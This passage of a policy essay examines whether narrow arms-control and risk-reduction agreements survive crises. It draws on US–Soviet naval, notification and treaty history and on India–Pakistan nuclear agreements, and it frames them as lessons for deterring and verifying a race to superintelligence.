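With V at 900 and p at 0.1, the punishment c must exceed 100. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a racing state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. If that costs 45, the punishment need only exceed 50. These figures are invented, but if V is world domination, even a small chance of success calls for an enormous punishment. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift from sabotaging AI projects to broader attacks, which are more likely to start a war.

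Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the probability of the whole chain, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show how several fairly likely steps can produce an unlikely outcome.

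Hendrycks and Khoja want agreements as well as threats. They favour inspections and other forms of verification, but think rivals will accept these only when each can detect and stop a violation. Supporters of narrow agreements can answer that threats also depend on agreements. Governments that threaten each other's data centres need a way to explain what they will not tolerate. They also need a way to report accidents, because every unexplained failure could look like sabotage. However, the habit of covert sabotage would give each side good reason to disbelieve these reports. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. A state that could withstand a rival's breakthrough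 would have less reason to attack early.

### Where the two views part

Both sides expect undemanding agreements to last longer than demanding ones, but they disagree about whether design also helps. Supporters think that fixed dates, a narrow scope and a shared danger can keep an agreement going when its parties would otherwise drop it. Sceptics think these features are common in undemanding agreements, which survive because they require little. A commentary in South Asian Voices attributes the limits of arms control between India and Pakistan to their shared border, unequal power and violent history, none of which a better-drafted treaty would change. The survival of an undemanding agreement is consistent with both views, so the most useful cases are those in which an agreement became burdensome to keep, or in which two equally undemanding agreements between the same rivals had different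 outcomes.

When nobody answers a hotline, supporters suspect poor procedures or lack of practice, while sceptics suspect that the leader preferred to leave the rival guessing. Well-rehearsed hotlines are the best test, since lack of practice cannot explain their silence. Leaders who want to talk may also find an ambassador or an intermediary anyway. A hotline would then mainly save time, which matters more in a fast-moving crisis.

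The remaining dispute is whether AI resembles the subjects of the older agreements closely enough for either side to rely on them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) stress in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that private companies lead AI development, that the technology is digital, and that it may change while diplomats are negotiating. Nuclear inspectors could use neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can establish what an AI system will do. That is a problem both for anyone who wants verified limits and for a government that would rather rely on sabotage, since both need to know what the rival has built.

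## American and Soviet agreements in confrontation, 1963 to 2026

Washington and Moscow have signed every kind of agreement that supporters and sceptics argue about. They began with the 1963 hotline, which leaders used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. They later agreed to a safety code for warships, broad pledges of restraint, promises to report accidents and missile tests, and caps on nuclear weapons. The most severe test came in October 1973, when the two navies spent weeks within missile range of each other, seventeen months after agreeing to the warship code.

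### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other closely to gather intelligence, and each side's crews tried to drive the other's away. The Naval Historical Foundation (2018) reports that one history lists some 250 hostile encounters before the two navies agreed on rules. Some ended in collisions, and both governments feared that one might start a war. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement, because they treated the matter as practical and kept it away from politicians. The US Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

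The agreement governs what crews do when their ships meet, but does not limit the number of ships or where they may sail. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, commanders must take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in crowded sea lanes. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance. Ships manoeuvring near each other must use accepted international signals, and the two navies added signals of their own in the first year. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges.

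When a captain thought the other side had broken a rule, his navy quietly recorded the event. If it was serious enough, the navy raised it with the other navy through a naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy. Unresolved cases went to a yearly meeting of admirals. The U.S. Naval Institute describes these reviews as non-political and hidden from the press. At one of them, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the agreement, which would have been much harder to do in public.

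The agreement's one large gap is that it has no rules for encounters between submerged submarines, which were among either navy's most secret operations. The United States insisted on this omission.

### Two fleets off Crete

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet Union supplied the Arab armies, the United States supplied Israel, and both sent more warships to the eastern Mediterranean. In *A Tale of Two Fleets*, Goldstein and Zhukov (2004) reconstruct the standoff partly from the journal of Yevgenii Semenov, a staff officer with the Soviet squadron. The squadron grew from 52 ships on 4 October to 96 on 31 October, while the US Sixth Fleet grew from 48 to 60. The number of anti-ship missiles the Soviet force could fire in its first salvo rose from 20 to 88.

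Whichever fleet fired first could cripple the other, so each had a reason to attack first if war seemed certain. The White House made this worse by ordering the American carriers to stay in a small area south of Crete as a political signal. This made the carriers easy to target, and Soviet missile ships followed them closely. The Americans responded by keeping the most dangerous Soviet ships targeted.

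On 19 October Admiral Daniel Murphy, the commander of the Sixth Fleet, sent the Soviet commander a semaphore message asking him to comply with the 1972 agreement and stop aiming guns and missiles at American ships. The State Department also complained to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. Soviet staff officers were convinced that American aircraft were breaking the agreement just as much, but the naval staff ordered the squadron to comply more closely, and for a short time it did. The agreement was therefore used and briefly had an effect. Goldstein and Zhukov show this with evidence from the side that received the complaints, which is rare.

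The improvement did not last. On 25 October the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations peacekeeping force that excluded both superpowers, and the fighting on land stopped. The next day Soviet ships began practising attacks, using the American carriers as targets. The agreement forbade simulated attacks because the targeted crew cannot easily tell a practice attack from preparation for a real one. Semenov wrote on 30 October that everybody was waiting only for a signal.

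The two navies followed other parts of the code more closely. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, drew on letters from American commanders and found no collisions or other dangerous incidents between the navies in the Mediterranean in 1973. He did find minor violations, in which Soviet crews trained guns and missile launchers on American ships, fired flares at aircraft and shone searchlights at night. But the carrier groups used the agreed signals, and Soviet ships stayed out of their formations. Soviet ships had harassed the Sixth Fleet at close quarters during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, before the agreement existed. They did not do so in 1973, even though the Soviet force was far stronger and the crisis more dangerous.

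The comparison with 1967 is the best evidence that the agreement changed behaviour, but it covers only one pair of crises, and relations had improved between them. Bouchard credits the peaceful outcome to other causes: neither government wanted to fight, the two communicated frequently, and American commanders were cautious. A sceptic can also point out that tension at sea fell only after Washington let the carriers leave their fixed area on 30 October, as Murphy had suggested several days earlier, and that no rule about signals could have had this effect.

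The two fleets kept some rules and broke others, and the difference fits the sceptics' argument about how much states must give up to comply. The ship-handling rules were easy to keep because a Soviet captain who could threaten a carrier with missiles from a distance gained little by nearly ramming it. Obeying the ban on aiming weapons and simulating attacks was harder, since it meant giving up readiness for a battle that the first salvo might decide. The ship-handling rules were still worth having. With nearly 160 warships crowded into one sea and missiles ready to fire, a collision could have convinced a captain that the battle had begun.

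### Grander promises in the same war

The two governments had also made promises that went beyond safety at sea. In the Basic Principles of May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promised to show restraint and agreed that seeking advantage at the other's expense was inconsistent with good relations. In June 1973 they signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which required the two countries to consult urgently whenever a dispute seemed to risk nuclear conflict.

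Four months later, the United States and the Soviet Union were arming opposite sides in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. On 24 October, with Israel still attacking an encircled Egyptian army, Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together and warned that the Soviet Union might act alone if the United States refused. The Soviet Union put seven airborne divisions on alert. Early the next morning, without first consulting the Soviets, the United States raised the readiness of its forces worldwide to Defense Condition 3, well above the peacetime level.

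Little evidence suggests that anyone acted differently because of the pledges, though two events can be cited in their defence. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had flown to Moscow on 20 October to negotiate the ceasefire, which was a form of consultation. Bouchard thinks Brezhnev's warning itself made a clash less likely, because without it American officials would have had to guess what the Soviet troop movements meant. But two nuclear powers whose partners were at war had good reason to talk whether or not they had signed anything. Of the four usual signs of survival, only the first is easy to find here. The documents remained in place, but they set no scheduled duties.

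The political pledges were less precise than the naval rules, but they also demanded far more, so vagueness may not be the only reason they failed. A ship's crew can see a gun pointed at them, whereas almost any policy in the Middle East could count as seeking an advantage. Goldstein and Zhukov explain that Moscow risked a confrontation if it helped its Arab partners and the loss of valuable ports if it did not. Better drafting would have made a Soviet breach easier to prove, but Moscow would still have risked losing the ports if it withheld help.

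### The naval talks after Afghanistan

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 tested the naval agreement in another way. It was not an acute crisis between the two countries, because their forces did not come close to fighting, but Washington was looking for ways to punish Moscow. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), the naval historian Winkler describes how close Washington came to using the agreement's annual review for this purpose.

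In April 1980 the USS Harlan County went to the Barents Sea to watch a Soviet exercise. The United States alleged six Soviet violations of the agreement there between 11 and 18 April and two more by the end of the month. The next review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already considered postponing it or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan, and the head of the US Navy now considered postponing it too. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponement because the Soviet side might accuse the Americans of breaching the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. Cancelling the review would also have deprived the Americans of the proper place to complain about what had happened to the Harlan County.

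The American delegation went but refused the usual lavish entertainment outside Moscow. This annoyed its Soviet hosts, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Later meetings were equally plain. Soviet visitors, who had toured New York in 1979, saw a home and garden shop in Virginia in 1981. The talks stayed cordial through 1983. That year John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that when the Americans raised a recurring kind of Soviet harassment at the review, "those practices stopped." The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers objected.

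Lehman had an interest in praising an agreement his own department ran, but his account includes an American concession, which counts in its favor. The talks also let the United States show displeasure by cancelling the dinners while keeping the meeting. An agreement with nothing to cancel except its core work would have been a more likely target.

The agreement came under strain again in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then interfered with American vessels searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) records that the Americans protested through the agreement and the interference stopped. It also reports that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first ten years, but gives no figures.

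In a review of Winkler's book on the subject, Air University notes that the two navies cooperated partly because of political tension. The meetings were therefore not simply insulated from the dispute, since officers had more reason to attend when collisions were more dangerous. The meetings were still taking place in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea, when the U.S. Navy reported a session in Moscow.

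### Reporting accidents and missile launches

The Cold War agreement that most resembles a promise to report AI incidents is the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War of September 1971, usually called the accidents agreement. Each side promised to guard its nuclear weapons against accidental and unauthorised use. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems or signs of interference with them, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to announce in advance any test launch of a missile that would fly beyond its territory in the other's direction.

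The condition about risk left each government to judge its own accidents, much as Arden's officials did in the invented port case. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the destruction of the airliner, Soviet satellites mistakenly signalled that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Moscow did not tell Washington, and the public learned of the event only in the 1990s. The agreement's wording allowed Soviet leaders to keep quiet, and they had a strong reason to do so, because a notice would have revealed that their warning system was unreliable at a time when they feared an attack.

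Four years earlier, in November 1979, a training programme falsely showed on American screens that a large Soviet attack had begun. After news of the false alarm leaked, Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter to protest.

Moscow was more forthcoming about an accident it could not hide. In October 1986 an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda, and the Soviet government informed Washington the next day. The report may have calmed American officials, but the submarine was on the surface close to the American coast and would have been difficult to miss. The accidents agreement is still in force, but the two governments have a poor record of using it except when they had little to lose by being honest.

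Two later agreements removed much of this discretion. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and the centres opened the following year. State Department officers staff the American centre around the clock, and the Russian one belongs to the Ministry of Defence. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the link as a secure channel for rapid notices under arms control agreements. Some people want to copy it for AI. The messages are short and follow a fixed format. Presidents do not use the centres to bargain, and the watch officers have no authority to negotiate.

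The launch notification agreement of May 1988 requires each government to notify the other of every long-range ballistic missile it launches from land or from a submarine. The notice is sent a day ahead and gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. Sending these notices is one of the simplest tasks of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, because neither government has to judge whether to report a launch.

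Most of the traffic came from New START, which required notices whenever missiles and bombers moved, entered service or left it. The State Department counted more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, or between five and six a day. Officers at both ends therefore had the kind of constant practice that supporters of an AI channel want. But that practice depended on the treaty. When the notices stopped in 2023, the line stayed open but lost most of its daily work.

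The launch notices continued. In March 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister caused alarm by saying that all notifications had stopped, but a day later he clarified that Russia would keep announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. The United States made the same commitment.

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said that Russia had warned the United States shortly beforehand through the risk reduction channel. The Kremlin said that it had given 30 minutes' warning but had not been obliged to give any, because the missile was of intermediate range and the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range weapons. Russia therefore gave a warning that no agreement required, even though American weapons were being used against it.

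Sceptics can reasonably discount this warning, because Russia had its own reasons to give it. It wanted Western governments to notice the Oreshnik but not mistake it for a nuclear attack. The United States showed similar caution without an agreement when it postponed a routine missile test in March 2022, soon after Putin put Russian nuclear forces on higher alert. In the repeated game, a state gains little by launching a missile without notice and risks a great deal, so the promise to give notice almost enforces itself. The agreement and the centres added speed, because Russian officials could send the warning in a familiar form, over a line that was sure to be monitored, in the half-hour available.

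Advance notice of a launch can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the people monitoring the radar. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and took it for a possible American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the case from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

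### Limits without a treaty

SALT II, the June 1979 treaty to cap long-range missiles and bombers, never entered into force. In January 1980, within days of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never took it up again.

Both governments nevertheless kept to much of the treaty. Carter said the United States would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. President Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty as "fatally flawed" but continued the policy. In 1985, when a new submarine would have taken the United States over one of the limits, he ordered an older one dismantled. The Soviet Union also retired submarines as it built replacements, but it never made the overall reduction that the treaty would have required if it had entered into force. Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations,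 and that November the United States exceeded them by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

The unratified SALT II limits on strategic weapons lasted almost seven years, through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the suppression of the Solidarity movement in Poland and the tensions of 1983. They lasted longer than supporters of narrow agreements might have expected, partly because each side checked compliance with its own satellites and other sensors. Neither had to admit inspectors or hold meetings that an angry government could cancel. Disputes arose over the part of verification that did need cooperation, when the United States accused the Soviet Union of encoding the signals from its missile tests to hide information about the missiles.

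Sceptics have a simpler explanation. Downs and colleagues stressed that SALT II left room for both arsenals to grow, and American commanders feared that the Soviet Union, with its missile factories already running, could expand its arsenal faster without limits. The dismantled submarine shows that the treaty had some effect, but not that either side gave up anything it considered vital.

### New START, piece by piece

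New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and backed the limit with inspections, data exchanges and daily notices. When relations collapsed over Ukraine, the limit and the measures supporting it did not all fail at the same time.

| Part of the treaty | After Russia's suspension in February 2023 | Since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 on-site inspections a year | Stopped; none had taken place since early 2020 | No right to inspect |
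| Detailed data on forces, twice a year | Russia stopped in February; the United States withheld its own from March | No duty to share |
| Notices of movements and changes | Russia stopped in February; the United States stopped in June | No duty to notify |
| Cap of 1,550 deployed warheads | Both said they would stay within it | No binding cap |
| Notice of long-range missile launches | Continued under the 1988 agreement | The 1988 agreement still applies |

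Inspections under New START, which sent foreign officers onto military bases, stopped first and never resumed. Russia later stopped sending data and notices in protest over Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own, hoping this would bring Russia back, but it did not, and each side lost information about the other. Sending data and notices was not physically difficult, so the sceptics' argument that agreements become targets in a crisis explains their loss better than difficulty does.

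Without inspections, the State Department could not certify that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, and in its report on 2024 it said that Russia might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. An excess that small would have little military importance. Under the original inspections, American officers could have counted the warheads on a missile they chose at short notice, giving the two governments an actual count to argue about.

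Russia then offered to keep observing New START's central limits informally after the treaty ended. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called instead for a new and improved treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) noted that the two arsenals were no longer under binding limits and that no negotiations on new ones were under way, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* quotes the arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov, who thought an informal arrangement would be largely symbolic because inspections would not resume.

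When New START expired, it lost even its legal status, but the older agreements did not depend on it. The hotline, the accidents agreement, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the risk reduction centres and the duty to announce missile launches all remain, as does a 1989 agreement that each side will give the other two weeks' notice of a major strategic exercise each year. Apart from the rules on how ships and aircraft behave, these agreements mostly require the two governments to send each other messages, and none limits how many weapons either side may have.

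Supporters of narrow agreements predicted this pattern, but so did sceptics. The New START notices are harder for the supporters to explain. Russia stopped sending notices of bomber movements but kept sending advance notices of missile launches, though both take about the same effort. The bomber notices belonged to a treaty that Russia wanted to suspend as a protest, while the launch notices protect Russia from a mistaken American reaction. Ease of compliance was therefore not enough to keep Russia sending notices when stopping them could serve as a political signal.

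### Giving a rival better locks

Some cooperation cannot be suspended because one side has already given the other what it needs. The main nuclear example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation from above. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. American officials then saw an advantage in having the Soviet Union protect its weapons too, since an unauthorised launch by a Soviet officer would be as dangerous to Americans as one by an American officer.

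In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American approach to coded locks on nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly for a Soviet audience. He could convey the idea of a lock without revealing how to build or defeat one. This required no treaty, and Soviet engineers would still have the knowledge in a later crisis. It is unclear whether they needed it, since the Soviet leadership already kept tight control of its warheads and had its own reasons to develop locks.

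The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this and later American decisions in his study *Keep your enemies safer*. He argues that the technology affects what rivals can share. They can share a simple safety idea in a speech or a paper. For more complex systems, specialists from both sides must work together, often for years, because engineers do not write down much of the practical knowledge that makes the systems effective. These specialists need a level of trust that their governments may not have.

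Such trust allowed the United States and Russia to cooperate on nuclear security in the 1990s. After the Soviet collapse, American money and equipment helped Russia guard its warheads in storage and on trains, and scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together to protect nuclear material. This is weak evidence about crises, because the two states were no longer open enemies. As hostility returned, the cooperation shrank. In December 2014, nine months after annexing Crimea, Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept most of the help with securing nuclear material. The fences and sensors already installed remained, but Russia had to maintain them alone.

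American and Chinese weapons laboratories began similar exchanges in the 1990s. These ended after American politicians accused China of stealing nuclear secrets, and the United States did not give China its nuclear weapon locks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it paid for training and for equipment to guard Pakistani nuclear sites, but it withheld the locks from Pakistan too. American officials worried about disclosing weapon designs, while Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden means of disabling the weapon.

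The usual tests are poorly suited to this kind of cooperation, because a lecture on locks creates no legal duty and officers cannot use it during a crisis as they would a hotline. If such cooperation works, it is because a lock on the other side's weapon holds in a crisis without any message or decision to cooperate. Sceptics can accept this account, since each government was protecting itself. Their objection applies more strongly to the joint programmes. These were the most useful form of cooperation for complex equipment, but Russia and the United States stopped them when each again had reason to fear what the other might learn.

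## India and Pakistan's nuclear agreements through repeated crises

India and Pakistan have openly fought each other three times since they agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, whereas American and Soviet forces never openly fought each other while their agreements were in force. On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the latest fighting, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of those installations for the 35th year in a row. Supporters of narrow agreements attribute the 1988 agreement's survival to its design, while sceptics think it has lasted because it requires so little of either country. The two countries also signed agreements on exercises, aircraft, missile tests and accidents. Some of these have fared worse, which helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

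### A promise that began with a feared air strike

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plants, perhaps with help from Israel or from Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, Mehmood (2024) writes that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart at a meeting in Vienna in 1983 that Pakistan would answer any such attack by striking the nuclear facilities in Mumbai. On 17 December 1985, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India and President Zia-ul-Haq of Pakistan publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites.

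Diplomats needed three rounds of talks to put the promise in writing. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India thought the yearly lists made this unnecessary and suspected that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce inspections, which it had long proposed. Pakistan denied this but dropped the clause. The two governments signed the agreement in Islamabad on 31 December 1988, brought it into force in January 1991 and exchanged the first lists a year later. It has no inspections and no committee to settle disputes.

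The ban covers nearly every kind of nuclear site, but the lists show only roughly where each one is. The 1999 lists, the only public ones, give positions in degrees and minutes without seconds. One minute of latitude is nearly two kilometres, so rounding alone can put a site about a kilometre from its stated position. According to Mehmood, the stated position marks the middle of a protected area with a radius of two to five kilometres. A site may therefore lie anywhere within three to six kilometres of the listed point, and a circle with a six-kilometre radius covers about 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the lists give only the position of a nearby town.

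A military planner could use such a list to mark an area to avoid, though an attacker could not use it to aim a missile. Mehmood assumes that both armed forces do mark these areas and load the coordinates into their weapons as places not to hit. That would be the agreement's most useful effect, but he has no document or witness to confirm it.

He also argues that a government may leave sites off its list without breaking the agreement, because the text does not say that the list must be complete. This reading is generous, since the agreement requires each government to report the location of "its nuclear installations and facilities" and makes no exceptions. Neither government has publicly accused the other of cheating, but neither could easily prove cheating without inspections. India and Pakistan jointly renounced chemical weapons in 1992, also without inspections, and five years later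 India disclosed that it had a stockpile.

### Rules for exercises, aircraft, missiles and accidents

In the winter of 1986–87 India held a military exercise, Brasstacks, so large that Pakistan feared an attack on its nuclear sites. The two countries signed two agreements in April 1991 to prevent such alarms. One requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major exercises, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). It also requires the two navies to keep their ships at least three nautical miles apart in international waters. The other bars combat aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of the other country's airspace.

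A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to notify each other before they test ballistic missiles. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), each government must give notice at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, the missile must come down at least 70 kilometres from it, and the flight path may not cross it. Both governments usually send these notices, but India failed to give notice of a submarine-launched missile, and experts disagree about how consistently the two sides report tests of short-range missiles.

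The agreement leaves out cruise missiles, which both countries have. Analysts have wanted to add them since India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan in 2022, although a rule about planned tests would not have covered that launch.

Under an agreement signed in 2007, India and Pakistan must each tell the other immediately about an accident with one of their nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive fallout or start a nuclear war. The agreement does not cover accidents at civilian reactors. The government that has the accident decides whether it is dangerous enough to report, as in the American–Soviet accidents agreement. Neither country is known to have had such an accident, so the agreement remains untested.

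### From the nuclear tests to Balakot

The non-attack agreement's clearest use in a crisis came on 28 May 1998. India had tested nuclear weapons earlier that month, and Pakistan was about to test its own. Early that morning Pakistan's foreign ministry told the Indian high commissioner that it had intelligence of a coming attack on its nuclear sites, and warned of the consequences. India replied that it would keep its commitments and named the non-attack agreement among them. Pakistan carried out its tests that day.

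The agreement let India repeat a specific promise, which was probably more reassuring than a general denial. But Mehmood's account does not show that anyone in Islamabad believed that promise. Pakistan also raised its fears with the United Nations and with American officials, who concluded that an attack was unlikely, and Israel sent assurances too. Any of these might have calmed Pakistan, or Pakistan might have tested its weapons on the same day without them.

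During the Kargil fighting of May to July 1999, neither side attacked a nuclear site. India wanted to keep the war small and ordered its aircraft not to cross the Line of Control, so it had little reason to consider bombing a reactor far beyond that line.

The 2001–02 standoff was a harder test for the exchange of lists. Gunmen attacked India's parliament on 13 December 2001, India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two countries sent about a million soldiers to the border. They exchanged their nuclear lists on 1 January 2002, the same day each closed its airspace to the other's airlines.

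India and Pakistan also kept giving notice of missile tests. In May 2002, while their armies still faced each other, Pakistan tested three ballistic missiles in four days after telling India in advance. The two governments had not yet signed an agreement dedicated to such notices, but had pledged to give them in a memorandum signed at Lahore in February 1999. The 2005 agreement therefore formalised an existing practice, as sceptics would expect.

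In November 2008 gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people in Mumbai. India considered air strikes on Pakistan but decided against them, and five weeks after the attack the two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities as usual. In February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed Balakot, in Pakistan, and Pakistan struck back the next day and shot down an Indian fighter. The two countries still exchanged lists on 1 January 2020, although by then neither had a high commissioner in the other country.

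The exchange has never been late, but this is weaker evidence about acute crises than it seems. Of the five crises from Kargil to May 2025, only the 2001–02 standoff and the tension after the Mumbai attack were under way on 1 January. In the other three, the fighting had stopped months before the next exchange was due. Most of the record therefore shows that the exchange can survive long hostility. The January 2002 exchange is the best evidence that it can also survive the threat of imminent war.

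### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty. Pakistan answered that it would exercise its right to hold all its agreements with India in abeyance. South Asian Voices pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether Pakistan meant to include the nuclear agreements.

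Pakistan warned airmen of a missile test over the Arabian Sea planned for 24 and 25 April, which South Asian Voices took as a sign that the 2005 agreement was still working. This evidence is incomplete, because the agreement requires both a public warning to aircraft and ships and direct notice to the other government, and outsiders can see only the public warning.

On 7 May India fired missiles at nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it said militants were using. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian fighters, and India later admitted losing some. Over the next two days both countries sent drones across the border and exchanged heavy artillery fire. On 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha and the Nur Khan base, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at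 Indian bases. A ceasefire began that afternoon. President Trump announced it and took credit for it, while India said the two armed forces had arranged it directly.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called this an "unusually severe military crisis" and thought that some of the bases India struck probably had nuclear roles, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The institute also found that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The non-attack agreement protects places that hold nuclear material, so it would not cover an air base merely because aircraft there could carry nuclear weapons. India's targets were compatible with the agreement, but a government determined to avoid anything nuclear would not have chosen them.

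Soon after the ceasefire, NTI credited the non-attack agreement with keeping the two sides from irreversible escalation and wrote that no nuclear facility had been damaged. It offered no evidence that an Indian or Pakistani planner had removed a target because of the agreement. Fifteen months later, a retired Indian general questioned whether every nuclear site had been left undamaged.

### A drone in the Kirana Hills

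Pakistan tested parts of its nuclear weapon designs in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, in the 1980s, and some analysts think it stores weapons or equipment in tunnels there. During the fighting, videos and satellite images spread online with claims that India had bombed the hills and caused a radiation leak. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who briefed the press on Indian air operations, said India had not hit them. Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026) reports that Pakistan stayed quiet about the claims for more than a year. It may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to whatever the hills contain.

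The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear safety worldwide, said that, as far as it knew, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation. Its statement answered the rumour of a leak but did not establish whether anything had struck the hills.

In August 2026 Anil Chauhan, who had been India's most senior military officer during the conflict, said that something had probably hit the Kirana Hills. India had sent loitering munitions, which are drones that circle in search of a target and then dive onto it, to Sargodha. According to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026), Chauhan explained that one of them found no radars to attack, ran low on fuel and came down on the hills. He added that Bharti had been right to say India did not target the hills, which is a narrower claim than saying India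 did not hit them.

Reports differ on how certain Chauhan was. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports him saying only that the drone may have hit the site. Another retired general, Dhruv Katoch, told the Indian news agency IANS that the hills were hit "very, very accurately", whatever India had intended (*Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident*, 2026). Such accuracy would be surprising from a drone that had run out of fuel, and Katoch did not say how he knew. Neither government has published evidence of what the drone struck or what damage it did.

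If Chauhan is right, India did not break the non-attack agreement, which forbids actions "aimed at" damaging a nuclear site and does not mention accidents. But the episode weakens the argument that the lists prevent accidental attacks. If the site was on Pakistan's list, the Indian armed forces either had not programmed the drone to avoid it or could not keep the drone away. If Pakistan had left the site off, India had no official coordinates to program in. Incomplete lists may therefore put the most sensitive sites at greatest risk of accidental attack.

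The two countries' other agreements did not cover the accident either. The 2007 agreement would have required India to report an accident with its own nuclear weapons, but not a conventional drone falling on a Pakistani nuclear site. India is not known to have told Pakistan anything at the time. The impact came during the most intense bombing in decades, and Pakistani commanders could have mistaken it for the start of a campaign against their nuclear forces. Katoch thinks the United States became seriously involved only after the hills were hit. If so, danger near a nuclear site may have helped end the fighting by alarming Washington, without the agreement playing any part.

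### A collision at sea

The 1991 exercise agreement was also tested on 15 September 2026, when an Indian and a Pakistani warship collided in the Arabian Sea during a Pakistani naval exercise. The Straits Times' *India, Pakistan trade blame and protests over navy collision* (2026) reports that each government summoned the other's senior diplomat and blamed the other's ship for manoeuvring dangerously. Each also accused the other of breaking the agreement, which at least means both still considered it binding.

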